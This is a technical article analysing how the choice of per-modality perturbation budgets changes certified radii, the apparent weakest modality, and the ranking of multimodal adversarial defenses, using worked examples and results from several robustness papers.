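Suppose the constants are 3 for an image and 4 for a lidar point cloud measured in metres, and the margin is 2. The square root of 3² + 4² is 5, so the joint ℓ2 radius is 1/5 = 0.2. If both perturbations have the same norm, each can be up to 0.14. If only one modality changes, its perturbation can be up to 0.33 for the image or 0.25 for the lidar.

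Suppose the developer now stores the point cloud in centimetres and adjusts the encoder so that its outputs stay the same. A one-unit change in the lidar input is then a centimetre instead of a metre, so the lidar constant falls from 4 to 0.04.

| Lidar unit | Lidar constant | Joint radius | Largest certified image change | Largest certified lidar change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 cm |
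| Centimetre | 0.04 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.33 cm |
| Kilometre | 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 25 cm |

Switching to centimetres raises the radius by two thirds, although the model hasn't changed and the certificate covers only a sixtieth of the original lidar displacement. Switching to kilometres makes the lidar guarantee slightly larger than the original, but the image guarantee nearly disappears.

An intermediate step in the proof avoids this problem. Before combining the perturbations into one norm, the SAGG researchers show that no class score can change by more than Σ L_m·‖δ_m‖. The prediction is therefore safe whenever this sum is below half the margin, which in the example means:

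3‖δ_image‖ + 4‖δ_lidar‖ < 1

Each product stays the same when the unit changes, so the condition does too. The region it certifies is larger than the ball of radius 0.2 and contains it, with the ball touching the region's edge at an image change of 0.12 and a lidar change of 16 cm. A tester who has the constants and the margin can use the condition with any joint constraint. With scale factors of 1 in the original units, the largest certified strength λ is 1/7 for q = ∞, 1/5 for q = 2 and 1/4 for q = 1. These are the reciprocals of the three worst-case rises for model A, because the constants equal its sensitivities and half the margin is 1.

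Another reason for caution is that the published radii are estimates of robustness, not guarantees. On Kinetics-Sounds, the paper estimates Lipschitz constants of 8.74 for the audio encoder and 6.31 for the video encoder after ordinary training, and 4.83 and 4.26 after SAGG training. The lower constants and a larger margin raise the mean radius from 0.073 to 0.185. The paper calculates the constants from the encoders' derivatives, using power iteration on the validation data. An encoder may be steeper at points that weren't tested, and the theorem needs an upper bound on its steepness throughout the region.

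### Whole words in a shared budget

An attacker can use any fraction of an audio budget but must replace whole tokens in text, so a joint budget can be split between the two in only a few ways. Suppose a tester takes the limits in the PTA paper, 10% of tokens and 0.01 on audio samples, as the scale factors for a joint test. In a 20-token sentence, the attacker can replace zero, one or two tokens, and each choice leaves a different audio budget.

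| Tokens replaced | Audio budget left, q = 1 | Audio budget left, q = 2 | Audio budget left, q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0087 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

In a 10-token sentence, the text scale factor is one token. Replacing one token uses the whole budget under any finite q, so the attacker can change the text or the audio but not both. A test on short captions may therefore be labeled as a test of split-budget attacks even though the attacker could not split the budget.

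Rounding also matters more in a joint test than in a test of text alone. For a 15-token sentence, 10% is 1.5 tokens, and a text-only attacker can replace one token whether or not the tester rounds the limit down. In a joint test with q = 1, one replacement leaves a third of the audio budget if the limit is 1.5, but none of it if the tester rounds the limit down to 1. The tester should use the unrounded limit in the scale factor and require only the number of replacements to be whole.

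The formula for the worst-case rise no longer applies, because the loss has no gradient between one word and two. Instead, let T(w) be the largest rise in loss from replacing w words, and let V_a be the sensitivity to audio. If the audio part is still roughly linear and the two effects add up, the worst case for finite q is the largest value, over all permitted w, of:

T(w) + V_a · (1 − (w/s_text)^q)^(1/q)

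Suppose V_a is 4, the text scale factor is two words, and replacing one word raises the loss by 3 but replacing two raises it by only 3.5. Under q = 1, the attacker can raise the loss by 4 with audio alone, by 3.5 with text alone, or by 3 + 2 = 5 with one word and half the audio budget. The mix is more damaging because the first word accounts for most of the loss increase from text, much as a partial rotation can in the image tests. Under q = 2, replacing one word leaves about 87% of the audio budget, for a total of 6.5. Under q = ∞, the attacker can replace both words and use all the audio budget, for a total of 7.5.

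The small number of steps makes the search easier to organize. For each permitted number of replacements, the tester can search for damaging sentences and then run the audio attack on each one with the remaining budget. Keeping only the sentence that does the most damage alone could miss another that works better in combination with altered audio. For the 200 one-word variants from the earlier example, a 100-step audio attack on each takes 20,000 gradient calculations per test input, so a tester with a large model would have to limit the search to the most promising sentences.

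MMCert's approach extends naturally to text because it only counts elements, although its experiments on RAVDESS and KITTI didn't include text. Sentences are short, so each altered word affects many samples. If the defense keeps 5 of 20 words, one altered word leaves 75% of the samples untouched and two leave 55%. Two altered words would require a lead of about 0.89 even if the attacker left every other modality alone, so the model would have to give the same answer on nearly every sample, each containing only a quarter of the sentence.

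## How normalization changes which modality appears weakest

The sensitivity V_m = s_m·‖g_m‖* is the product of a scale factor s_m, which the tester chooses, and a gradient norm ‖g_m‖*, which depends on the model and the input. When two modalities have similar sensitivities, changing the normalization can change which one appears weaker.

### Where the order switches

Suppose the loss gradient in the running example has an ℓ2 norm of 0.10 for the image and 0.20 for the audio clip. If both have an ℓ2 budget of 1, the attacker can raise the loss by 0.10 through the image and 0.20 through the audio, so the audio looks weaker. If each budget is instead 1% of the clean norm (194 for the image and 40 for the audio), the budgets are 1.94 and 0.40. The attacker can then raise the loss by 0.194 through the image and 0.080 through the audio, so the image looks weaker.

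The order switches where the two sensitivities are equal:

s_image × 0.10 = s_audio × 0.20, so s_image / s_audio = 2

The image looks weaker than the audio under any rule with a ratio above 2, and the reverse is true below 2. The table applies five rules from earlier sections, with ℓ∞ limits converted to ℓ2 by assuming that every coordinate changes by the maximum allowed.

| Rule | s_image / s_audio | Modality that looks weaker |
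|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on every value of both | 0.97 | Audio |
| Equal ℓ2 budgets | 1 | Audio |
| Equal share of the standard deviation | 2.4 | Image |
| 8/255 on the image, 0.01 on the audio | 3.0 | Image |
| Equal SNR | 4.85 | Image |

Changing the norm can also reverse which modality looks weaker. With ℓ∞ budgets, the relevant gradient norm is the sum of the absolute entries, which for a given ℓ2 norm is larger when the gradient is spread evenly over more entries. Suppose the image gradient has equal magnitude on all 150,528 values, while the audio gradient has equal magnitude on 16,000 samples, a tenth of the total, and is zero on the rest. The sums are then 0.10 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8 for the image and 0.20 × √16,000 ≈ 25.3 for the audio. The image therefore looks weaker under equal ℓ∞ budgets, although the audio looks weaker under equal ℓ2 budgets.

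A real test set has no single switching ratio, because gradients differ between inputs and the loss isn't linear. But a tester can attack each modality at several budgets and look for pairs of budgets, one from each of two modalities, that leave the same accuracy. If the budgets set by every reasonable normalization rule fall on the same side of those pairs, the ranking of the two modalities doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

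### Six modalities at the same budget

Liao and colleagues tested ImageBind and two similar encoders, UniBind and LanguageBind, using AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They concluded that non-visual inputs such as audio and point clouds are especially vulnerable. The table shows their accuracies for UniBind, the only encoder they tested on all six modalities, including data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames.

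| Input and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ImageNet | 82.9% | 4.0% | 78.9 | 95% |
| Images, Places365 | 38.6% | 0.6% | 38.0 | 98% |
| Video, MSR-VTT | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 | 51% |
| Video, UCF-101 | 74.3% | 20.3% | 54.0 | 73% |
| Event camera, N-ImageNet | 12.7% | 6.2% | 6.5 | 51% |
| Point clouds, ModelNet40 | 71.8% | 0.0% | 71.8 | 100% |
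| Thermal images, LLVIP | 72.9% | 8.9% | 64.0 | 88% |
| Audio, ESC-50 | 70.6% | 7.7% | 62.9 | 89% |

These numbers support the claim about point clouds but not the one about audio. At all three budgets, all three models lost a larger share of their clean accuracy on both image datasets than on audio. *RLBind* tests LanguageBind at 2/255 and 4/255, also finds a larger relative loss on images than on audio, and describes the vision side as particularly vulnerable.

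The claim about audio could still be right under another normalization. Liao and colleagues don't report how they scaled each input before the attack, and the ranking of modalities depends on that scaling. Suppose a tester sets each budget to the same share of the input's standard deviation. For an image with a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 2/255 is about 3%. The matching audio budget depends on what the attack perturbed.

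| Assumed scaling | Audio budget that matches 2/255 on images | Input that looks weaker for UniBind |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels on [0,1]; waveform with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.8/255 | Images |
| Pixels and spectrogram both rescaled to unit variance | 2/255 | Images |
| Pixels on [0,1]; spectrogram rescaled to unit variance | 8/255 | Audio |

The last row compares images at 2/255 with audio at 8/255. UniBind's audio accuracy falls to 1.5% at 8/255, a loss of 98%, compared with 95% for ImageNet. The order of the two modalities also reverses for ImageBind and LanguageBind. The input is more likely to be a spectrogram, at least for LanguageBind, because its audio encoder has the same vision-transformer design as its image encoder. Even then, two scalings are possible, and they give opposite results.

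The result for point clouds is less sensitive to this choice. Suppose Liao and colleagues scaled each cloud to a unit sphere, with an RMS distance of 0.7 from the centre. The coordinates then have a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the matching budget is 3.2/255, which is larger than the 2/255 that already reduced accuracy to zero. Matching by SNR gives 1.6/255, slightly below 2/255. For the 4.5 m car, 2/255 is a shift of 1.8 cm along each axis. Because accuracy is zero at the smallest budget tested, the data don't show how much smaller a budget would have had the same effect.

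The order of modalities also varies between models. At 2/255, UniBind lost 51% of its accuracy on MSR-VTT videos and LanguageBind lost 99%. Video is therefore among UniBind's strongest inputs in this test and LanguageBind's weakest.

### Colour and infrared

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked two inputs that seem much easier to compare. Their model, MFNet, labels each pixel of a street scene using a colour image and a thermal infrared image. They set the same limit on the change to any pixel value in both images, at 10, 20 or 40 levels out of 255. Their main measure was intersection over union (IoU) under attack divided by IoU on clean images, where IoU measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. Lower values mean more damage.

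| Attack and input | 10 levels | 20 levels | 40 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on colour | 0.419 | 0.381 | 0.350 |
| FGSM on infrared | 0.546 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| PGD on colour | 0.528 | 0.369 | 0.286 |
| PGD on infrared | 0.552 | 0.406 | 0.332 |

Under FGSM, colour looks much weaker than infrared at 10 levels, but infrared looks slightly weaker at 40. At 20 levels the order depends on the metric, because the colour attack lowers IoU more and the infrared attack lowers average per-class accuracy more.

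This reversal comes from the attacks. At 10 levels, FGSM's single step damaged the colour input more than PGD's many steps did, so PGD can't have found the worst case. A tester should keep the more damaging attack at each budget. Colour is then weaker at all three budgets on both metrics.

Some other normalization rules change that order. A colour image has three values per pixel, while an infrared image normally has one. If every value changes by the same number of levels, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is therefore √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large for colour as for infrared. To equalize the ℓ2 norms, the tester would need to allow about 17 levels on infrared for every 10 on colour.

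Rough interpolation between the published results suggests that 10 levels on colour do about as much damage as 18 on infrared. The ℓ2 rule would allow 17 on infrared, so colour would still look slightly weaker. But 20 levels on colour match only about 27 on infrared, and the rule would allow 35, so infrared would look weaker. Even for two images of the same scene, the order depends on whether the tester limits the change to each value or the change to the image as a whole.

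### Sound and faces

Chen and colleagues concluded that audio-only attacks barely affect their active speaker system. At the setting where the video attack lowered mean average precision to 77%, the audio attack lowered it only from 100% to 99%. The perturbation limits were 0.5 for video and 0.0005 for audio.

The paper doesn't give units for the two limits. If video pixels run from 0 to 255 and audio samples from −1 to 1, the video attack changes each pixel by at most half a level. For signals as strong as those in the running example, the SNRs would be 48 dB for video and 46 dB for audio. The thousandfold difference between the limits would then come mostly from the units, and the test would be close to an equal-SNR comparison, with video much the weaker input.

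If the samples were 16-bit integers, however, a limit of 0.0005 would be a tiny fraction of one integer step. The audio attack would have changed almost nothing, and the 99% would be weak evidence of the system's robustness to audio attacks.

A rule based on human detection might also change the order of the modalities. Chen and colleagues showed five volunteers 12 pairs of original and attacked clips, and the volunteers matched a reference clip correctly in 32 of 60 trials (53%). The attacks altered sound and video together, so the audio noise could have been far below what people can hear while the video change was only just below what they can see. Raising the audio noise to just below what people can hear might have done more damage.

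*SoundBreak* found that attacks on audio alone can cause wrong outputs, but its smallest budget, 0.3, is 600 times Chen and colleagues' audio limit if both use samples on [−1,1]. The two findings are compatible because they come from different systems and very different amounts of noise.

Chen and colleagues suggest that video may be weaker than audio because a clip has far more pixels than audio samples. Grey face images of 112×112 pixels at 25 frames per second have 313,600 values per second, about 20 times as many as audio sampled at 16 kHz. Part of the gap could therefore come from the effect of dimension on ℓ∞ attacks, and that part might disappear under an ℓ2 rule, as with colour and infrared.

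### When the model relies on one input

A modality can also look weak because the model depends on it. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, trained a network to recognize events from an audio waveform and a video frame. The network was 72.4% accurate on clean Kinetics-Sounds data. An FGSM attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 lowered its accuracy to 36.4% when applied to the audio and 26.4% when applied to the video frame.

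Video would probably remain the weaker modality under an equal-SNR rule, because the audio attacker already had the larger budget relative to its signal and still did less damage. For signals like those in the running example, a full perturbation of 0.06 has an SNR of 4 dB on the audio and 18 dB on the image.

Models trained on a single input help explain the result. A video-only model was 66.1% accurate and an audio-only model 36.0%, so video carries most of the useful information. Comparing each attack with the accuracy available from the other input alone gives a different picture:

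| Attacked input | Accuracy from the other input alone | Accuracy under attack | Additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 66.1% | 36.4% | 29.7 points |
| Video | 36.0% | 26.4% | 9.6 points |

Audio is the greater problem by this measure, because the combined model would do far better if it could ignore the attacked sound. The comparison is approximate, since the single-input models were trained separately. It still separates how much the model depends on an input from how badly an attacker can mislead it through that input, which a plain accuracy score combines.

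Which modality looks weaker can also depend on how a model combines its inputs. On a dataset of musical instruments, Tian and Xu compared a network that places the audio and video features side by side with one that adds them together. Both were 88.5% accurate on clean data and 45.2% accurate under the video attack. Under the audio attack, the first was 51.9% accurate and the second 35.6%, so video looked weaker in the first network and audio in the second. The test set had only 104 videos, so the gaps between the two attacks correspond to seven videos for the first network and ten for the second.

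In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang and colleagues found that audio was the weaker modality on Kinetics-Sounds, the opposite of Tian and Xu's result. This held for the ordinary model in the previous section and for three robust training methods. The budgets differ in size as well as norm. On a 224×224 image, Yang and colleagues' ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows an RMS change of less than one level out of 255, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 allows every value to change by up to 15 levels. The models also differ, so the disagreement can't be attributed to normalization alone.

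Yang and colleagues explain that a model comes to rely on one modality during training if that modality is enough to classify most examples. The model then learns little from the other modality and gives the preferred one more weight in its decision.

It makes no difference to an attacker whether an input is fragile or the model relies on it too much, but a developer needs to know which problem to fix. A more robust audio encoder addresses fragility, while overreliance calls for a change in how the model is trained or combines its inputs.

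### Little accuracy to lose

A model can't lose more accuracy than it started with, so low initial accuracy can make a modality look robust. At 2/255, UniBind's accuracy on event-camera data fell by only 6.5 points, from 12.7% to about 6.2%. Event data looks by far the most robust of the six modalities when ranked by points lost, but weaker than audio, which kept 7.7%, when ranked by accuracy under attack.

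Dividing by clean accuracy helps but doesn't make the tasks equally hard. UniBind lost 51% of its clean accuracy on one video dataset and 73% on the other, a difference of 22 points within the same modality. The number of classes also matters. ImageNet has 1,000, many of them similar, so a small change to an image may be enough to push it toward a wrong label. The thermal dataset has only two, so random guessing would be right about half the time. UniBind's clean accuracy there was 72.9%, about 23 points better than guessing, which makes its 88% loss difficult to compare with a similar loss on audio.

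A fairer test would use the same labels for every modality, for instance by pairing sound and video recordings of the same events. It could also include only examples that the model classifies correctly from each modality alone. Accuracy would then start at 100% for every modality, although the remaining examples might be unusually easy.

### A stronger search in one modality

A modality can look robust because the attack on it is poor. Text is the main example, because the attacker has to search for replacement words. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* attacks text with BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacements. BERT-Attack had noticeably lower success rates than the paper's image attacks.

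A word search usually examines few of the permitted sentences. The 20-word sentence in the earlier example allowed 19,200 ways to replace one or two words. A greedy search might pick the most important word, try its 10 permitted synonyms, keep the best one, and do the same for a second word. It would test 20 altered sentences and miss any pair of replacements that works only in combination.

Suppose a greedy search for text attacks leaves a model 60% accurate, while trying every sentence within the budget would leave it 45% accurate. If the image attack leaves accuracy at 50%, images look weaker under the greedy search and text looks weaker under the full search, even though the budgets are the same. A tester can check for this by running the full search on a sample of short sentences and counting the successful attacks that the greedy search missed.

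Continuous inputs have the same problem. Liao and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks on thermal images, excluding the targeted ones because the task has two classes. The thermal results are therefore looser upper bounds on robust accuracy than the others. On LanguageBind's audio at 4/255, they found an accuracy of 4.1%, compared with 14.25% in *RLBind*, which appears to rely on a single adaptive version of PGD. Different test clips or preprocessing may explain some of that gap, but a weaker attack would also produce a higher measured accuracy.

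True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. A higher measured value therefore shows that the attack's search failed, even without a second attack for comparison. After Liao and colleagues trained a small added network on attacked examples, UniBind's accuracy on point clouds was 31.0% on clean data but 61.5% at 8/255, possibly because the attack targeted the original model instead of the trained one. On ImageNet, accuracy after the same training was 63.8% on clean data and 4.7% at 8/255. The training appeared to move point clouds from the weakest modality to one far stronger than images, but the 61.5% figure can't support that ranking.

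## How normalization changes which defense appears robust

A defense often protects one modality better than another. When a tester compares two defenses across several modalities, the perturbation budgets determine how much protection on each modality counts, so a different normalization can change which defense appears more robust.

### A worked reversal

Suppose defenses A and B both classify the running example's image and audio clip correctly with the same margin, so the same rise in loss would cause an error in each case. Under A, the loss gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 for the image and 0.20 for the audio. Under B, the norms are 0.10 and 0.08. A therefore protects the image better, and B the audio.

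An all-source adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 1 in each modality can raise the loss by 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 under A and by 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 under B, so B looks more robust. If each budget is instead 1% of the clean norm, the budgets are 1.94 and 0.40. The rises are then 0.177 under A and 0.226 under B, and A looks more robust. The two defenses tie when:

0.05·s_image + 0.20·s_audio = 0.10·s_image + 0.08·s_audio, so s_image / s_audio = 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4

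B looks more robust below this ratio, and A looks more robust above it. The table applies the five rules from the previous section, with a strength of 1 for equal ℓ2 budgets and 1% for the standard-deviation and SNR rules. The rises can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | s_image / s_audio | Rise under A | Rise under B | Defense that looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on every value of both | 0.97 | 3.12 | 2.22 | B |
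| Equal ℓ2 budgets | 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | B |
| Equal share of the standard deviation | 2.42 | 0.1285 | 0.1290 | Practically tied |
| 8/255 on the image, 0.01 on the audio | 3.0 | 1.41 | 1.54 | A |
| Equal SNR | 4.85 | 0.177 | 0.226 | A |

The type of adversary matters too, since with q = 1 in the joint constraint the order switches at a ratio of 2.

If one defense has the smaller gradient in every modality, normalization cannot reverse the ranking. The scale factors are all positive, so that defense always has the smaller weighted sum of gradients. Solving for the switching ratio would give a negative number, which no normalization can produce.

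If the margins differ, the tester should first divide each gradient norm by the defense's margin. If A's margin is 2.5 times B's, A's norms become 0.02 on images and 0.08 on audio, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for B. A is better on images and equal on audio, so no choice of budgets can put B ahead.

This argument relies on the first-order approximation. At larger budgets, a defense that wins every test that attacks one modality could still lose to an all-source adversary, for instance if it protects each input by checking it against the others.

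### Crossings within one modality

Normalization can also reverse the ranking of defenses within one modality, because changing the scale factor makes the attack stronger or weaker. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert and Göpfert (2019) proposed plotting a model's error against the perturbation size instead of reporting it at one size. If the curves of two defenses cross, their ranking depends on whether the budget is below or above the crossing.

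Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found several such crossings among published CIFAR-10 models. The table shows robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, converted from their error rates.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
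| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. In the running example, switching from equal numbers to equal SNR divides the audio budget by five. A change that large would be enough to reverse several of these rankings. The models are small and old, but Risse and colleagues also prove that such reversals are possible in general. For any two separate sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

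Changing the norm can create or remove a crossing, even for linear classifiers. A classifier whose weights are spread evenly over many inputs is less robust under ℓ∞ budgets than one would expect from the ℓ2 norm of its weights, as with the gradients in the previous section.

Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. A developer can also fit a defense to such a test. On two simple image datasets, the error curve of one defense changed slope near the budget used in training, which Risse and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting to that budget.

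### How VARMAT works

VARMAT, the training method Zhang and colleagues introduced in November 2025, uses the relative feature budget from the first section, ε_m = λ‖x_m‖. They set the budget on features partly because some inputs, such as tables of medical data, have no standard limit on how far an attacker may change them.

With this budget as the scale factor, the sensitivity V_m is λ·‖x_m‖·‖g_m‖, where g_m is the loss gradient with respect to the features. The researchers divide each modality's product by the total to obtain its share of the vulnerability, v_m, and then use a softmax function to calculate the weights that divide the budget:

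v_m = ‖x_m‖·‖g_m‖ / Σ_k ‖x_k‖·‖g_k‖
w_m = exp(v_m/T) / Σ_k exp(v_k/T)

The temperature T controls how unevenly the attack divides its budget. If three modalities have vulnerability shares of 60, 30 and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 gives them weights of 52, 29 and 19%. At a temperature of 0.05, more than 99% of the weight goes to the most vulnerable modality.

The researchers use these weights to attack models but not to train the defense. The fast training methods they build on use single-step attacks, and most of these methods reuse perturbations from earlier rounds of training. Changing each modality's budget every round interferes with that. VARMAT instead adds a penalty to the training loss:

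penalty = β · Σ_m ‖g_m‖

The penalty is largest for modalities with steep gradients, so training prioritizes flattening those gradients. The coefficient β is 1,000 for CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset that combines video, audio and text. It is 50 for UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset with the same three modalities, and for AVMNIST, which combines images and audio.

### VARMAT's results in feature space

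Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to four fast versions of adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy without and with VARMAT at λ = 0.5. PGD is the ordinary attack, and V-PGD divides its budget according to vulnerability with T = 0.5.

| Training method | CMU-MOSEI, PGD | CMU-MOSEI, V-PGD | UR-FUNNY, PGD | UR-FUNNY, V-PGD | AVMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.8 → 68.5% | 55.1 → 64.9% | 40.5 → 56.4% | 38.2 → 54.0% | 1.8 → 3.1% |
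| FGSM-EP | 63.8 → 68.6% | 58.9 → 65.0% | 49.4 → 57.2% | 47.7 → 54.5% | 0.4 → 11.1% |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.8 → 67.5% | 58.7 → 64.2% | 46.5 → 54.3% | 44.5 → 52.4% | 1.2 → 4.5% |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.7 → 65.6% | 53.6 → 58.2% | 41.2 → 59.6% | 35.8 → 58.0% | 1.2 → 5.7% |

VARMAT improves every result in the table. The paper's headline gains of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 percentage points are the largest on each dataset. The average gain over the four methods under PGD on CMU-MOSEI is 6.3 points. Clean accuracy changed little in most cases, but on AVMNIST it fell from 67.7% to 62.2% with FGSM-EP, the method with the largest gain on that dataset.

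The attacks may not have found the worst case. PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget long. Unless it starts from a random point, it uses the full budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. With three modalities and T = 0.5, V-PGD cannot give one modality more than 79% of the weight, although to first order the best attack puts all the weight on the most sensitive modality.

How the attacker divides the budget also affects how the training methods rank. Without VARMAT, FGSM-PCO beats FGSM-RS by 6.0 points under PGD on CMU-MOSEI but loses by 1.5 points under V-PGD. The same reversal occurs on UR-FUNNY. The models and λ are the same under both attacks, so a tester who reports only one division of the budget could recommend the wrong method for an attacker who uses the other.

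### A defense that can shrink its own budget

VARMAT's penalty leaves out the feature size ‖x_m‖, although the vulnerability formula includes it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that penalizes the full product, ‖x_m‖·‖g_m‖. They call this variant the "trap" because training can lower its penalty by shrinking the features. They compared the two methods on CMU-MOSEI, first with attacks on features and then with attacks on the encoders' inputs.

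| Training method | Features, λ = 0.5: trap | Features, λ = 0.5: VARMAT | Inputs, λ = 0.1: trap | Inputs, λ = 0.1: VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 75.83% | 68.49% | 7.15% | 9.58% |
| FGSM-EP | 74.52% | 68.58% | 29.51% | 50.03% |
| FGSM-MEP | 74.31% | 67.46% | 13.74% | 39.33% |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.80% | 65.58% | 2.76% | 53.67% |

The trap outperforms the other defense by 6 to 7 points in all four feature-space tests but does worse in all four input-space tests, by 51 points with FGSM-PCO. This is the clearest published example of a budget rule reversing the ranking of two multimodal defenses.

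A defense can change its own relative feature budget because it produces the features that determine that budget. In the earlier example of shifted embeddings, adding a constant vector made the relative budget about ten times larger without changing any output. Training can remove such an offset, which shrinks the budget to about a tenth and leaves every clean prediction and gradient the same.

Robust accuracy in feature space could rise sharply after this change, while an attack on the camera image or the recording would be as effective as before. Training can't shrink a budget based on the raw input. Shrinking all the features uniformly wouldn't help, because rescaling doesn't change the effect of a relative budget.

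Fixed embedding budgets have the opposite loophole, which the earlier text defenses closed by normalizing their embeddings. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* also normalizes the undefended baseline's embeddings, so normalization can't explain the defense's advantage.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the trap's results as overfitting to the feature-space constraint, because the trap was nearly as accurate under that attack as on clean data. This fits the shrinking-features explanation, but the accuracies alone don't prove it. Removing an offset would not change robustness to input attacks, yet the trap did much worse than VARMAT against them. The trap's encoders may have become more sensitive to their inputs, or penalizing feature size may have left the gradients steeper than VARMAT's penalty did.

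The comparison has other weaknesses. The two tests differ in λ as well as in their targets, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered inputs may lie outside their natural range. The input-space test includes only the trap and VARMAT, so it doesn't show whether VARMAT is better there than ordinary fast adversarial training.

The input-space results also reverse the order of VARMAT's versions. FGSM-PCO with VARMAT is the weakest of the four in feature space and the strongest in input space. FGSM-RS with VARMAT is within 0.1 points of the best in feature space but does worst in input space, with 9.58% accuracy. A developer who relied only on the feature-space results could choose the version that is least robust when the attacker alters the inputs.

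VARMAT's penalty depends on the units of the features because it adds up the gradient norms without scale factors. This amounts to giving every modality the same ℓ2 budget, while the tests use relative budgets. In the worked example, the penalty would be lower for B (0.18) than for A (0.25), although A is more robust under relative budgets. Enlarging the features, as in the earlier embedding example, would also lower the penalty without making the model more robust to a relative attack. VARMAT's gains suggest that this mismatch did little harm on the three datasets, but on data with very different feature sizes the penalty could favour the wrong modality.

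### When a defense ignores one input

Some defenses look robust because they barely use one of the modalities under attack. Tian and Xu found this in 2021 when they compared defenses for audio-visual models, using an FGSM budget of 0.06 for both the audio waveform and the video frame. One defense, PCL, pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. Another, MinSim, trains the model to make its audio and video features less similar. The table gives their accuracy on recordings of musical instruments.

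| Defense | Clean | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked | Average under attack | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.46% | 51.92% | 45.19% | 15.38% | 37.50% | 0 |
| PCL | 83.65% | 81.73% | 37.50% | 36.54% | 51.91% | 9.60 |
| MinSim | 91.35% | 70.19% | 46.15% | 36.54% | 50.96% | 16.35 |
| Video-only model | 81.73% | 81.73% | 11.54% | 11.54% | 34.94% | −9.29 |

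PCL has the higher average under attack because it loses only 2 points when the attacker alters the audio. Tian and Xu conclude that PCL relies mainly on video. They therefore propose a second score, relative improvement, which adds clean accuracy to the average under attack and subtracts the same sum for the undefended model. MinSim leads on this score because it is 7.7 points more accurate on clean data.

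The relative improvement score gives equal weight to a point of clean accuracy and a point of average accuracy under attack. MinSim would still lead if clean accuracy had only an eighth of that weight. PCL's 0.95-point lead on average accuracy under attack is much less secure, because it amounts to about one of the 104 test videos.

Lowering the audio budget could reverse even that lead. At a budget of zero, accuracy under the audio attack equals clean accuracy, 83.65% for PCL and 91.35% for MinSim, and the joint attack is the same as the video attack. The averages are then 52.9% for PCL and 61.2% for MinSim, so MinSim must overtake PCL at some audio budget between 0.06 and zero. For signals like those in the running example, an equal-SNR rule would set the audio budget to 0.012, a fifth of the original. That would help MinSim more than PCL, since PCL has almost no audio losses to recover,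 and a gain of one video would be enough to erase PCL's lead.

The relative improvement score doesn't fully correct for reliance on one input. On Kinetics-Sounds, the undefended video-only model scores 4.55, above the 4.02 of a defense that makes audio and video features more alike. Stronger attacks also change how defenses rank. On the instrument data under FGSM, Tian and Xu's complete defense, which combines MinSim with a memory of clean features, beats PCL on average accuracy, 56.41% to 51.91%. Under an iterative attack with momentum, PCL leads 38.14% to 36.86%.

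*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) later found larger gaps between defenses on Kinetics-Sounds, where it attacked eight audio-visual models with separate limits for sound and video. Methods based on adversarial training outperformed other defenses, including Tian and Xu's, by 10.9%. The paper's own training method beat the next best, a certified method from Yang, Wei and colleagues, by only 2.28% on average. A moderate change in either limit could plausibly reverse the smaller gap but is less likely to reverse the larger one.

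### What an average gain can mean

The defense of Yang and colleagues protects against adversaries that alter a single modality by looking for the input that doesn't match the others. An "odd-one-out" network estimates the probability that each modality has been altered. The model then combines several ways of merging the inputs, each leaving out one modality, and gives more weight to those that exclude the modality most likely to have been altered. Yang and colleagues leave the encoders unchanged and train only the new network and the layers that merge the features.

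They tested the defense with three inputs on each of three tasks:

| Task | Budgets | Reported gains over earlier robust methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing actions in kitchen videos | 8/256 on video frames and motion, 0.8 on audio spectrograms | 7.8–25.2 points |
| Detecting objects in KITTI street scenes | 16/256 on colour images and two kinds of depth map | 19.7–48.2 points |
| Classifying sentiment in film reviews | 8/256 on video, 0.8 on audio features, one replaced word per sentence | 1.6–6.7 points |

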